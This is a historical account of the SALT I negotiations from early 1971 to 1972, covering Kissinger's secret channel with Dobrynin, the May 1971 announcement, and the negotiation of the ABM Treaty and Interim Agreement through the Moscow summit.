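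Kissinger's February draft letter was a fairly complete outline of an agreement, with a deadline of 1 July 1972 for a full agreement on offensive weapons, a five-year term, and the right to modernise or replace missiles within the frozen number. Dobrynin reviewed it with him at the White House on the evening of 22 February. Dobrynin preferred a date for finishing construction to one for starting it. Kissinger thought the two would have much the same effect, since nobody would begin a silo in April that they could not complete by January. Dobrynin also thought July 1972 unrealistic, and Kissinger gave him six more months. Dobrynin suggested removing the two paragraphs on MIRVs because it was self-evident that the agreement would permit them. He thought the letter should be ready before 15 March, when the delegations were due to meet in Vienna.

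The Soviet reply took 18 days and was disappointing. It repeated the December proposal for an ABM agreement first, after which Moscow would be willing to discuss a freeze. Dobrynin explained that his government could not easily focus on specific dates before the Communist Party congress, due to open on 30 March, and that a shorter letter would be easier to handle. Kissinger took the dates out, and on 16 March he and Dobrynin agreed on a joint text. Kissinger told Nixon that the chance of Soviet acceptance was better than even.

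Kissinger had achieved his main aim, which was to keep an ABM agreement tied to a freeze. He had also added a rule that a new missile could replace only one of the same category, so that the Soviet Union could not replace old, smaller ICBMs with heavy SS-9s. But to get this far he had accepted the phrase "strategic offensive weapons" without a definition, and he warned Nixon that Moscow might use it to bring bombers and forward-based systems back into the talks. The freeze had been attractive in January because it avoided the argument over those systems, which the undefined phrase had now partly reopened.

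Moscow did not accept the joint text. Late in March it sent a note, printed in the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, that approved a freeze in principle but postponed the details until after an ABM agreement. Kissinger discussed the note with Dobrynin by telephone and wrote an alternative on his copy, under which the two governments would finish discussing the freeze when they concluded the ABM agreement.

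Kissinger could do little more until the Soviet party congress ended on 9 April. He and Nixon spent these weeks guessing at Soviet politics. Nixon supposed that the Soviet military opposed arms control while the civilians saw the economic case for it. They were encouraged when Brezhnev gave a conciliatory speech and emerged from the congress as the clear leader. In late April Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had finally accepted the basic bargain.

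### Semenov talks to Smith

Meanwhile, Smith's delegation had returned to work in Vienna with instructions that did not reflect the private talks. On 26 March it formally proposed four Safeguard sites for the United States and one site at Moscow for the Soviet Union. The delegation had objected that the Soviet Union would not accept this, but Nixon ordered it anyway, partly because he was asking Congress for money for a fourth site. The Soviet delegates thought the proposal absurd. Their government had already seen Kissinger's February draft, which asked for three sites.

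Soviet diplomats could also test whether Smith would accept less than Kissinger would. On 10 March Dobrynin pressed Smith to consider an ABM-only agreement that the two countries could finish that year. Smith kept to his instructions. Kissinger was furious with Dobrynin when he read Smith's report, but he had made the manoeuvre possible by not telling Smith about the secret talks.

Semenov went much further in May. At a dinner on the 4th, acting on new instructions and speaking from a written brief, he suggested to Smith that an ABM agreement might be accompanied by some restraint on ICBMs. Two days later, two junior Soviet delegates took aside Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, and urged a positive response. On the 9th, Semenov talked to Smith for five hours on a boat trip. Smith was surprised that the Soviet delegation was responding to proposals he had never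 made. He thought he had received an important Soviet offer and sent it to Washington.

Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on the morning of 11 May. According to the transcript published by the State Department, he said that Semenov's ideas were the main lines of his own offer, and that Nixon would regard a reply through a subordinate as a "personal affront". Dobrynin said Semenov was known in Moscow for being able to talk for five hours about anything, and insisted that he had no authority and that this was "just a delegation fishing".

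It is hard to tell whether Smith's or Semenov's account was right. Smith understood Semenov to be offering an ABM agreement and a freeze at the same time. According to a telegram that Dobrynin read out, Semenov had told Moscow that he had only repeated the old position, with the freeze coming after the ABM agreement. Semenov may have let slip more than he reported, or Smith may have heard more than Semenov said. Little in the transcript supports Kissinger's complaint that this might be a deliberate attempt to go around Nixon. Burr concludes that Kissinger cared less about the diplomatic problem than about Nixon getting the credit.

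The complaint still helped. The next day Dobrynin produced a text that no longer limited ABMs to the capitals, a condition Kissinger had refused to accept. Kissinger now wanted the letter to make clear that the delegations would work out the freeze alongside the ABM treaty, not merely "discuss" it. Dobrynin replied that another referral to Moscow would take two weeks. He offered the word "simultaneously" for the public announcement, but it did not appear in the final version. Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in a separate note. Dobrynin remarked that in nine years as ambassador he had never known his whole government to work on every sentence.

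### Telling the American government

Kissinger told Smith about the announcement over breakfast on 19 May. According to Smith's memorandum of the conversation, he found the drafting imprecise and expected critics to complain that the two countries had merely agreed to agree. He also thought the announcement weakened the American bargaining position because it took an ABM agreement for granted. Kissinger said it was too late for further changes. Smith replied that he cared about the product, not the process, and that the product was good, but he refused any responsibility for the wording.

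Rogers heard from Nixon the same morning and was very upset. He told Haldeman that he did not need to take part in such talks, but did need to know about them. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, accepted the news but warned that it would now be harder to get Congress to fund Safeguard. That afternoon, Nixon and Kissinger had the American delegates brief them on the Vienna talks but did not reveal that those talks were about to change completely. Smith told his colleagues that evening.

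### The announcement of 20 May 1971

Nixon read the joint statement on television at noon on 20 May, and Moscow released it at the same time. Its operative text was four sentences long.

| Clause | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The governments would "concentrate this year" on an agreement to limit ABM deployment | ABMs had priority, and 1971 was the target | The number and location of sites; whether negotiators had to finish with ABMs before turning to anything else |
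| "Together with concluding" it, they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons | Neither government would sign an ABM agreement alone | Which weapons, from what date and for how long; what modernisation to allow; whether to negotiate both agreements in parallel |
| This would create better conditions for talks to limit "all strategic arms", which they would pursue actively | A comprehensive agreement would come later, if at all | Bombers, forward-based systems and MIRVs; any deadline |

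By agreeing to the words "together with", Moscow gave up the separate ABM agreement it had proposed in December, and Washington gave up waiting for equal ceilings on everything. But the two sides could still sign the agreements together without negotiating them together. Soviet negotiators took advantage of this when the Vienna talks resumed after the announcement, saying they would discuss the freeze only once the ABM agreement was complete. Kissinger protested to Dobrynin on 27 May and told the American ambassador in Bonn, Kenneth Rush, to drag out the Berlin talks until Moscow gave way.

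The legal form was also unclear. The private letters referred to an ABM "treaty" but only an "agreement" on offensive weapons. Laird seems to have pointed out that this difference favoured the Soviet Union. Kissinger advised Nixon to say that the negotiators would work out such details.

Few outsiders noticed these gaps. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. Accord*, a report from Washington on 21 May, described a new mood of optimism and said Nixon thought an interim agreement was possible by the end of the year.

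### Were submarines covered?

The announcement mentioned neither submarines nor ICBMs. Kissinger had raised submarines himself on 9 January and included them in his draft of 15 March, although critics have often treated the missing SLBMs as an oversight on his part. He seems to have thought he could leave them for later. He then changed his language to suit whatever was easiest to agree. He dropped SLBMs on 28 January, restored them in the March draft, and accepted Dobrynin's broader wording a day later on the ground that it did not alter the substance. By 19 May he was telling Smith that the halt applied to ICBMs.

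Smith wrote in his memoirs, which Garrity and Mahan quote, that he pointed out the missing freeze on SLBMs when Kissinger showed him the documents. Smith's memorandum of the breakfast records no such objection. He may have raised it and left it out of the memorandum, or hindsight may have altered his memory, since the omission was a famous mistake by the time he published the memoirs.

Leaving submarines out of the freeze was a serious concession, because they were the fastest-growing part of the Soviet missile force, increasing by about 110 launchers a year by SIPRI's count. Kissinger had some excuse for concentrating on ICBMs, because American intelligence had just discovered new silo construction and he was worried about the SS-9. But he had no need to concede the point in January, when Dobrynin had offered nothing in return. American negotiators brought submarines back into the freeze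 only in the spring of 1972, helped by Kissinger's secret trip to Moscow.

### Did the channel break the deadlock?

Kissinger argues that he used the channel only when the normal negotiations were stuck, and that the options he took to Dobrynin came from the government's own studies. He estimates that the official negotiators conducted at least 90 per cent of SALT. He concedes that the "procedural and human cost was high", and does not recommend the method to others.

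The record supports him on the main point. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on ABMs alone in December and was still asking for one in mid-March. By May it had accepted limits on some of its offensive weapons at the same time and dropped its demand that ABMs be restricted to the capitals. The delegations had made no comparable progress since the previous August.

Kissinger told the press that the Soviet Union had helped break the deadlock by accepting a link between offensive and defensive limits. Smith objected that Moscow had insisted on this link from the start and had only partly moved away from it in late 1970. Smith was right, as Kosygin's demands in 1967 show, and this makes the Soviet concession look smaller. Kissinger had recovered a principle that both governments used to share. But the Soviet Union had wanted to count American aircraft under that principle, and in 1971 it agreed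 to go ahead without settling the question. That was a real gain, and Smith liked the result when he first saw it.

In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Garthoff objects to who did the negotiating, contrasting the channel with delegations that represented all the key agencies and had those agencies' staffs behind them. Kissinger had expert help from his own staff, including Sonnenfeldt, who drafted the March memorandum on the letters, but he had no one with a reason to object. A naval officer or a member of Smith's delegation would probably have asked about submarines as soon as the word "land-based" appeared.

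Kissinger also claims that working without an official record never caused a misunderstanding, and quotes Dobrynin in agreement. This is hard to accept, because his own staff's two versions of the January offer differed on how long the freeze would last, and within a week of the announcement the two governments were arguing about what "together with" meant. Some of that was surely Soviet tactics, but vague texts and the lack of agreed minutes made those tactics easy.

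### Could the delegations have done it?

Semenov's approach in May is the best evidence that the delegations could have reached the bargain without the secret talks. He put something close to Kissinger's bargain to Smith, who had never heard of it and saw at once that it might lead to an agreement. According to Kissinger's account on the telephone, junior Soviet delegates even said they had deliberately rejected four Safeguard sites and three without mentioning two, the number the 1972 treaty allowed. But Semenov was speaking four months after Kissinger had put the offer to Moscow, and his new instructions were probably a result of it. His approach therefore shows that the delegations could have completed the bargain once the Politburo had decided on it, but not that they could have persuaded the Politburo to do so.

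Smith never had the chance to try, because his instructions of March 1971 kept the August proposal and left no room for a simple freeze. Kissinger told him at breakfast that he had wanted the new approach in those instructions but that it had not worked out, and that secrecy was the only way to get the result. This is a weak excuse, since Nixon signed the instructions and could have ordered the delegation to offer a freeze, just as he ordered it to offer four sites to one. Laird and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, accepted the bargain when they heard about it, but by then the president was about to announce it, which made it easier to accept than if he had still been considering it.

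Congress was a better reason for secrecy. If it had leaked in February that Nixon was ready to trade away most of Safeguard, the system's opponents would have had little reason to fund it, and Jackson might have turned against the White House. Soviet leaders would then have had less reason to make concessions in return for limits on it. News of the Soviet interest in capital-only defences had already leaked from the official talks. The risk of leaks justified telling few people, but it does not explain why the chief negotiator had to be excluded, particularly when the Soviet leaders he was negotiating with knew.

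### Whether secrecy saved time

Kissinger could move faster than the agencies. In 1970 Smith's delegation presented a new proposal 76 days after asking for more freedom. In March 1971 Kissinger answered a Soviet draft in three days and had a joint text a day later. The channel also worked while the delegations were at home. If Nixon had saved the January offer for the opening of the Vienna round on 15 March, Moscow would have received it 65 days later than it did.

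Much of this head start saved no time, because the slow part was in Moscow. The Politburo did not decide until after the party congress, and it might have reached the same decision in May if Smith had made the offer in March. But it may have needed the extra two months of argument, in which case an open offer would have led to an announcement in July or later. The secret talks therefore seem to have saved between zero and two months. Almost all of any saving came from Kissinger dealing directly with Dobrynin on Nixon's authority, which he could have done with Smith's knowledge.

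The signing in Moscow came 372 days after the announcement. Garrity and Mahan attribute the slow progress to disagreement over what the channel had decided. Arms Control Wonk (2012) argues that the deception produced no better outcome and contributed to the later American backlash against SALT. The channel was not responsible for the whole delay. Dobrynin could not get even the word "simultaneously" into Kosygin's letter without going back to the Politburo, so insisting on a more precise text might have prevented any announcement in May, and the delegations would still have had to write a detailed ABM treaty. The channel was responsible for the problem over submarines, however, because Kissinger gave them up in January without asking for anything in return, when one question from his own negotiators might have stopped him.

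## May 1971 to May 1972: from a statement of principle to signed texts

The announcement of 20 May 1971 left open how many ABM sites each country could have, which offensive weapons the freeze would cover and when it would start. Smith's and Semenov's delegations needed three more rounds to settle them. They met in Helsinki from 8 July to 24 September 1971, in Vienna from 15 November to 4 February 1972, and in Helsinki again from 28 March until the day of the signing. Including the eight days of the fourth round that remained after the announcement, they were in session for 226 of the 372 days between the announcement and the signing.

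The ABM Treaty was slow to write because it was meant to last indefinitely. It had to restrain radars and interceptors that nobody had designed yet, so the delegates spent months on definitions. The freeze was easier to draft, but agreement was harder to reach because Smith now had to ask for the submarine limits that Kissinger had given up in January 1971.

Both governments also had less reason to hurry once they had set a summit date. According to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a secret history by State Department historians, Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed in August 1971 that Nixon would arrive in Moscow on 22 May 1972. The May announcement had said the two governments would concentrate on an ABM agreement in 1971, but after August the summit became the effective deadline.

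### The agreements of 30 September 1971

The two countries finished two smaller agreements first. In 1970 Semenov had suggested measures against accidental launches and joint action against third countries. The agreements left out the joint action, and the rest was uncontroversial. Rogers and Gromyko signed them in Washington on 30 September 1971, six days after the fifth round ended, and both took effect immediately.

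In the accidents agreement, each country promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Each also promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could create the risk of war. Each had to give notice before launching a missile beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

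The second agreement improved the hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow that had run over cable and radio since 1963. It added two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites, so that a broken cable would not cut the leaders off from each other. The circuits did not enter service until 1978.

Neither agreement limited any weapons, which is probably why they were easy to negotiate. They gave the delegations a result to report for 1971, as Dobrynin had suggested in January.

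### The ABM Treaty

The documents edited by Burr trace the treaty almost article by article. The table compares the two delegations' early positions with the final terms, including several agreed statements attached to the treaty.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | The capital, or three ICBM fields | The capitals only | The capital and one ICBM field each, with 100 interceptors apiece |
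| Place of the ICBM site | West of the Mississippi or east of the Urals | No mention of regions | At least 1,300 km from the site at the capital |
| ABM radars | Only inside a few small circular areas | Few limits | Six such areas at the capital; two large and 18 smaller radars at the ICBM field |
| Other large radars | No more powerful than the smallest American ABM radar of the type | A looser standard | The American standard, with exceptions |
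| Future technologies | Ban on deployment | No ban on unknown systems | Ban on deployment unless both countries agree |
| Verification | National technical means, without interference | The same | The same |
| Disputes | A standing commission | Accepted by September 1971 | Standing Consultative Commission |

The number of sites took the longest to settle. When the fifth round began, the United States had dropped its demand for four sites to the Soviet Union's one, but its new proposal would still have let it defend three missile fields while the Soviet Union kept only Moscow. A few weeks later Kissinger authorised an offer of two American sites to one Soviet site. At the end of August he admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". The administration had asked Congress to pay for them, and he thought they put pressure on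 Moscow. He also said he could not understand how the United States had come to accept defences of the capitals.

By the end of the fifth round, the Soviet delegation was proposing that each country defend its capital and one ICBM field. The treaty allows the same thing, so in one sense the Americans took seven months to accept a Soviet offer, though the Soviet position also changed in that time. In early April 1972 Moscow asked for two ICBM sites and one for the United States, because each Soviet missile field contained fewer launchers. After a dinner with Semenov on 10 April, Smith (1972) reported in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that the sites were the only real ABM issue left, and that Semenov was worried about how little time remained.

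The compromise on ABM sites came out of a skiing trip that both delegations took to Lapland in mid-April 1972. On the way back, Raymond Garthoff, speaking only for himself, suggested to two Soviet delegates, Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov, that each side be allowed to defend its capital and one ICBM field. The Soviet delegates wanted each site to have a radius of 150 kilometres instead of 75, so that their ICBM site would cover a number of missiles comparable to the American one. Eight days later in Moscow, Brezhnev read the whole scheme out to Kissinger, presenting it as a reflection of an American proposal. Kissinger was annoyed and objected that the 150 kilometres were one delegation member's idea, but both the scheme and the radius went into the treaty.

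The terms were equal, although the Soviet Union had little interest in defending a missile field and Congress had little interest in defending Washington. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the summit, anticipated complaints from critics about a "useless Washington defense that no one wants". In 1974 each country gave up its second site.

Among radars, the Americans worried most about phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically and can track many objects at once. The Soviet delegation wanted fewer limits on them than the American delegation did, but it accepted early on that new early-warning radars should stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, where they would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

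That left large radars built for other purposes, such as tracking satellites. The negotiators measured these by multiplying average power in watts by antenna area in square metres. The Americans wanted a ceiling of three million, and by late April the Soviet delegation seemed to accept it. In May the delegation asked for 50 million, perhaps under pressure from the Soviet military, but it accepted three million just before the summit. Radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance were exempt.

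The Americans had to negotiate among themselves over future technologies before they could raise them with Moscow. In July 1971 the Pentagon's representatives on the delegation argued that it would be unwise to block weapons such as lasers, while Smith wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable defence against missiles. Ronald Spiers of the State Department thought that limiting one kind of ABM and leaving the others unrestricted would only intensify the arms race. On 9 August David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, supported restrictions, but the Joint Chiefs opposed them. Kissinger wanted to postpone the question because such weapons would not be a practical problem until the 1980s.

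Nixon sided with Smith a few days later. He told the delegation to seek a complete ban on ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. For fixed systems on land, he wanted to ban the deployment of anything that replaced interceptors, launchers or radars, but to allow research and development, because the United States was interested in lasers. He also forbade the delegation to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid drawing attention to this interest.

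The Soviet delegation accepted the ban on mobile systems but resisted the rest. Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet delegate, said no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown. In December he asked why the treaty should forbid a new component that did the same job better and more cheaply. Garthoff, Grinevsky, Kishilov and usually J. Graham Parsons, the State Department's delegate, worked out a compromise in a small group. (Both Soviet members secretly wore recorders so their military could check that they gave nothing away.) Garthoff proposed defining an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, so the definition could also cover whatever replaced them.

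On 1 February 1972, almost seven months after the first cable asking Washington for guidance, the group settled on a separate agreed statement about systems "based on other physical principles". If either country created such a system, the two would discuss how to limit it, and neither could deploy it without amending the treaty.

Verification was much easier to agree on, because the American draft of July 1971 relied on national technical means, as Moscow wanted. By September both sides had agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other sensors. They had also agreed to create the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries could raise suspected violations without accusing each other in public. The commission could not impose a ruling. Either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

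On 30 November 1971 Shchukin proposed one of the treaty's most important clauses for the Soviet side, a ban on any defence of a country's whole territory. The Americans suspected that the Soviets were offering a broad promise in place of specific limits on radars and future systems. But Smith told Kissinger that the proposal was evidence that the Soviets accepted mutual deterrence, the theory Kosygin had found distasteful at Glassboro. In January 1972 Smith accepted the Soviet wish to make the agreement a formal treaty.

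### The freeze and the submarines

The Interim Agreement was much shorter than the ABM Treaty. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action, meant to limit competition while the two countries negotiated something better. The four main issues to settle were when the freeze would begin, which missiles counted as "heavy", how far a country could enlarge its silos, and how many missile submarines each could have.

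Kissinger's draft letter of February 1971 would have barred either country from completing new ICBM silos after 1 January 1972. The final text bans only starting new silos after 1 July 1972, so the Soviet Union could finish the 91 launchers that the CIA still counted as under construction in May. For submarines, the cutoff was the date of signature.

The two sides also disagreed about how long the freeze should last. The Americans wanted five years, while the Soviets first proposed 18 months. By late March 1972 Kissinger had persuaded Dobrynin to agree to three years, and Brezhnev accepted five in April.

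The Americans worried most about huge Soviet missiles like the SS-9. Article II of the agreement, reprinted in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, forbids converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. But it does not define "heavy", and the Soviet delegation refused to do so. The agreement also limited silo size, since a much bigger missile would need a bigger silo. The Americans first wanted to ban any enlargement, but the delegations compromised on a ban on "significant" enlargement without defining the word.

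Submarines were the hardest subject. On 7 January 1972 the Soviet delegation refused to include them, saying that the understanding between Kissinger and Dobrynin remained valid. By then Kissinger was trying to undo his mistake. He first suggested to Dobrynin that each country have 41 missile submarines, the number the United States had. In mid-March he said that the Soviet total might rise to the mid-50s if Moscow retired old ICBMs in exchange.

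Dobrynin was suspicious of an offer this favourable. "There must be some angle," he told Kissinger. "What is it?" Kissinger said there was no angle, only serious concern about submarines. One reason for the offer was that the U.S. Navy did not plan to deploy any more missile submarines before 1978, so a freeze could restrain only the Soviet Union. Dobrynin had noticed this too, and remarked that the agreement seemed timed to expire just as the United States was ready to start on its new Trident submarines.

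### Kissinger's secret trip to Moscow

Kissinger secretly visited Moscow from 20 to 24 April 1972. The Soviet leaders had been asking for such a visit for months, because he had gone secretly to Beijing in 1971 and they wanted equal treatment. Nixon agreed mainly because North Vietnam had launched a large offensive at the end of March and he wanted Soviet help in stopping it. Kissinger discussed arms control even though the talks on Vietnam went badly and Nixon had told him several times not to discuss other subjects if they did.

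On the 22nd, along with the plan for ABM sites, Brezhnev offered a Soviet limit of 62 modern submarines with 950 launchers. The American limit would be much lower. The figure of 62 originally came from Kissinger. He later told Soviet officials that he had started from American estimates that the Soviet Union already had 41 to 43 modern submarines, then added those it could build by retiring older submarines and ICBMs. Each country would have to scrap an old launcher for every new one it built above a starting level, but Kissinger and Brezhnev did not agree on that level.

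In *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told his deputy, Alexander Haig, "I arranged for some SALT issue to be left unresolved till the summit". That way Nixon could get credit for both the breakthrough and the signing. Kissinger doubted that the arrangement would hold, because the Soviets had had great trouble understanding what he wanted. He had also insisted so strongly on stopping further discussion in Helsinki that Gromyko left the meeting to telephone Semenov. In another message from the trip, published by the State Department, Kissinger predicted that a "hundred issues" would remain to settle at the summit, but warned that too many details would mean having Smith there.

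Nixon was angry but accepted the results. Admiral Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the submarine limits once the Navy got faster funding for Trident. Rogers and Smith were less happy. Both knew the United States was ahead in weapons the freeze did not cover, and they worried mostly about how unequal numbers would look. Smith thought the United States might be better off leaving submarines out than accepting Brezhnev's offer as it stood. Nixon replied "Bullshit" when Smith asked for wording that would leave room to bargain.

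### The mining of Haiphong

The Vietnam War nearly stopped the summit. Before leaving Moscow, Kissinger agreed with Nixon that if talks with North Vietnam on 2 May failed, there would have to be a "major onslaught on Haiphong", the country's main port (Kissinger, 1972, *Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Kissinger expected heavier bombing to make Moscow cancel the summit, and proposed that Nixon cancel it first to avoid the humiliation. Nixon was inclined to agree until John Connally, his treasury secretary, pointed out that Nixon would then get the blame.

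Nixon announced on 8 May that the United States was mining Haiphong harbour and resuming the bombing around Hanoi. Three days later he mentioned the summit to the Soviet trade minister, whose reply showed that it was still on. The defector Arkady Shevchenko, who had helped to prepare the meeting, recalled that the Soviet leadership never seriously considered cancelling. Brezhnev told Nixon in Moscow that going ahead had not been easy. Two days later, at Brezhnev's country house, he, Kosygin and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, took turns attacking Nixon over the war until almost eleven at night, when they all had dinner. Kissinger thought the Soviet leaders were producing a transcript to send to Hanoi.

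The invasion of Czechoslovakia had stopped a summit in 1968. In 1972 the Soviet leaders went ahead with one even though the American action had damaged Soviet ships. The texts were nearly finished, and the Soviet leaders also wanted American trade and had reason to fear being left out as Nixon improved relations with China. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered.

### Moscow, 22–26 May 1972

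On 19 May, Kissinger (1972) wired Smith that Moscow was complaining about the American delegation's slowness and that Nixon wanted a final agreement by the 24th. Smith replied as the summit opened, listing seven unresolved subjects in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. Four concerned submarines, and the others were heavy missiles, the location of the ICBM defence site and large radars.

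Nixon and Kissinger kept Smith's delegation in Helsinki, where it continued negotiating with Semenov while they negotiated in Moscow. Kissinger later admitted that it would have been better to bring both delegations to Moscow, and that vanity was one reason he had not suggested it. Neither group of Americans reliably knew what the other was doing. Kissinger cabled Smith that he never knew from hour to hour whom he would be meeting or about what. When Kissinger asked for advice about submarines on May 25, Smith wrote in his reply, which the State Department has published, that it was the best he could suggest in the time allowed.

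The trouble started on 23 May, when Nixon and Brezhnev themselves discussed missiles. Brezhnev accepted an American request to keep the ABM sites 1,500 kilometres apart, not knowing that the delegations in Helsinki had already compromised on 1,300. The lower figure stood. He then seemed to accept a complete freeze on the size of both silos and missiles. This had once been the American position, but Kissinger now advised Nixon against it, because the United States was still replacing its Minuteman missiles with the larger, MIRV-carrying Minuteman III.

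Nixon and Kissinger proposed instead that neither silos nor missiles grow by more than 15 per cent. Smith's military adviser in Helsinki saw at once that this too would halt the Minuteman III programme. The Minuteman III carried MIRVs, so Nixon had accidentally proposed a partial ban on American MIRVs after two years of refusing to negotiate one seriously. Smith suggested measuring the 15 per cent from the largest light missile on either side, the Soviet SS-11, which left the Minuteman plenty of room.

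Kissinger and Gromyko took over in a session that began at 1.15 in the morning. The Politburo had met in the meantime, and Gromyko withdrew Brezhnev's concessions. From then on, the two sides bargained over silos and submarines.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* records two sessions on 25 May with Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy premier who knew the weapons. Kissinger began by accepting a Soviet text under which silos would not grow at all. Gromyko then offered, as a concession to the Americans, to let silos grow as long as they did not grow "substantially". Kissinger said he did not want the concession. He had just got his own government to agree to the earlier text, and complained that "we can't do this every eight hours". He asked for a limit of 10 to 15 per cent, and Smirnov asked what would happen if a silo grew by 15½ per cent.

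On submarines, the two sides disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union could have before it had to start retiring old ones. Moscow claimed 48 modern submarines with 16 launchers each, or 768 launchers. Kissinger did not believe it had that many and preferred 740. But his 740 included about 100 missiles on two older types of submarine, the nuclear-powered H-class and the diesel-powered G-class, while Smirnov was counting only launchers on modern submarines. To show how little room he had to compromise, Kissinger let Dobrynin read secret cables between himself and Washington. One reported that the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA would rather delay the agreement than exempt the older submarines from the limit of 950.

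Shortly before leaving for *Swan Lake*, Kissinger noticed that the Soviet draft said "nuclear" submarines, and asked whether this included the H-class. Smirnov said that it always had. After the ballet, Kissinger offered to leave the G-class out unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on it. Gromyko would not answer that night. The meeting ended at 12.32 a.m., after the two sides agreed that they could not sign before Sunday the 28th.

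For the final day, the Nixon Library's *May 26, 1972* lists a meeting between the two sides from 11.15 a.m. to 12.25 p.m. The Soviet negotiators accepted the American terms on silos and G-class submarines, but insisted on signing that evening. Smith's and Semenov's delegations finished the final drafts on their way to Moscow, and typists were still redoing parts of the ABM Treaty after the delegations arrived. Nixon and Brezhnev signed on television in the Kremlin, after a dinner at the American ambassador's residence. The texts contained errors, so the two leaders signed corrected versions in private the next day.

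### The final limits

The Interim Agreement forbids new ICBM launchers but does not state a number, so the first row of the table gives how many each country had built or was building.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers before replacements begin | 656 | 740 |
| Most SLBM launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

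The third row can't simply be added to the first, because the Soviet Union had to retire 210 older launchers to go from 740 submarine launchers to 950, and the United States had to retire 54 to reach 710. If each country retired only ICBMs, its total would stay the same, at 2,358 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. In April 1970 the United States had proposed a ceiling of 1,710 for both.

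The American right to 710 submarine launchers was also mostly theoretical. On 28 May Nixon wrote privately to Brezhnev that he had no plans to exchange the old Titan ICBMs for more of them, which in effect kept the United States at 41 submarines.

The Soviet starting level of 740 was generous. About 30 of those launchers were on H-class submarines, which leaves 710 modern ones. If the American estimate of 41 to 43 modern submarines was right, and each had 16 launchers, the Soviet Union had between 656 and 688. It could therefore add roughly 20 to 50 launchers before it had to scrap anything, and it kept the G-class as well. Kissinger argued that Moscow could otherwise have had as many as 80 modern submarines by the end of the five years, though many analysts have since thought this projection too high. He had a better argument about the SS-9. In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant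 for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he answered an early attack by Senator Jackson by saying that the agreement stopped a deployment that could otherwise have continued indefinitely.

### What the deadline did

Smith thought that once two governments have agreed on a summit, they are unlikely to finish a major negotiation before it. He also thought the summit date put more pressure on the visitor than on the host, especially a visitor with an election six months away. Kissinger was proud of the speed, pointing out that SALT had taken two and a half years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty four. He denied that a self-imposed deadline had made him hurry, since he had been willing to let the Friday signing slip and had used Brezhnev's deadline against him.

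The last two days support Kissinger on this point. The Soviet side had already conceded the H-class on Thursday evening, but it accepted his terms on the G-class and the silos only after he gave up the Friday ceremony. The approaching summit probably also helped bring about Brezhnev's April offers on submarines and the length of the freeze, and the Soviet retreat on radars in May. Without a fixed summit date, any of these disputes could have lasted through the American election.

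Smith was right that the summit date also delayed the talks, but there is little sign that it delayed them by much. Kissinger stopped the discussion in Helsinki in late April and deliberately saved an issue for Nixon. But the delegations were still arguing over the wording of the article on ABM sites on 16 May, so they probably would not have finished more than a week or two earlier without the summit. On balance, the deadline almost certainly saved time.

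It also caused mistakes. The errors in the signed texts came directly from the rush on the last afternoon, and waiting until Sunday would probably have prevented them. The mistake over the silo limit was more serious. Kissinger did not realise that a 15 per cent increase in a silo's dimensions allows a much larger increase in its volume. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent to its volume, and making it 15 per cent deeper as well would add 52 per cent in total. The Soviet Union was planning a new missile, the SS-19, that was well over 15 per cent larger than the SS-11 but would fit in a silo whose dimensions had been increased by 15 per cent.

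The Reagan Library study blames this on gaps in Kissinger's knowledge of the subject, not on the summit, but the summit seems to have contributed. Smith's adviser had caught the Minuteman mistake immediately, and somebody in Helsinki could surely have done this calculation too if Kissinger had asked. Nixon refused to use a State Department interpreter because the department would then have received records of his talks, and this made misunderstandings more likely. At his first meeting with Brezhnev, the only other person present was a Soviet interpreter, who also wrote the record.

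Some faults that critics have blamed on haste had other causes. The Soviet delegation had refused to define a heavy missile long before May 1972, and a few more days in Moscow would probably not have changed its mind. In July 1972, when they no longer had a deadline, Kissinger and Dobrynin signed a secret clarification of the rules for G-class submarines. Kissinger had again left out the American delegation, and by an oversight the text would have let the Soviet Union put an entirely new missile on those submarines without counting it. The negotiators had spent almost seven months writing the ABM Treaty's passage on future technologies, but it caused the most legal trouble of any in the treaty when Ronald Reagan's administration argued in the 1980s that it permitted work on space-based defences.

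## May to October 1972: approval and entry into force

Nixon and Brezhnev signed both agreements on 26 May 1972, but both countries still had to approve them before they became binding. The agreements entered into force 130 days after the signing. The Senate consented to the ABM Treaty in early August with almost no opposition. The Interim Agreement took almost two months longer, mostly because senators disagreed about the future treaty meant to replace it.

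### A treaty and a joint resolution

Nixon sent the ABM Treaty only to the Senate, where two thirds of the senators voting must consent before a president can ratify a treaty. He sent the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution, which, like an ordinary law, needs a simple majority in each house and the president's signature.

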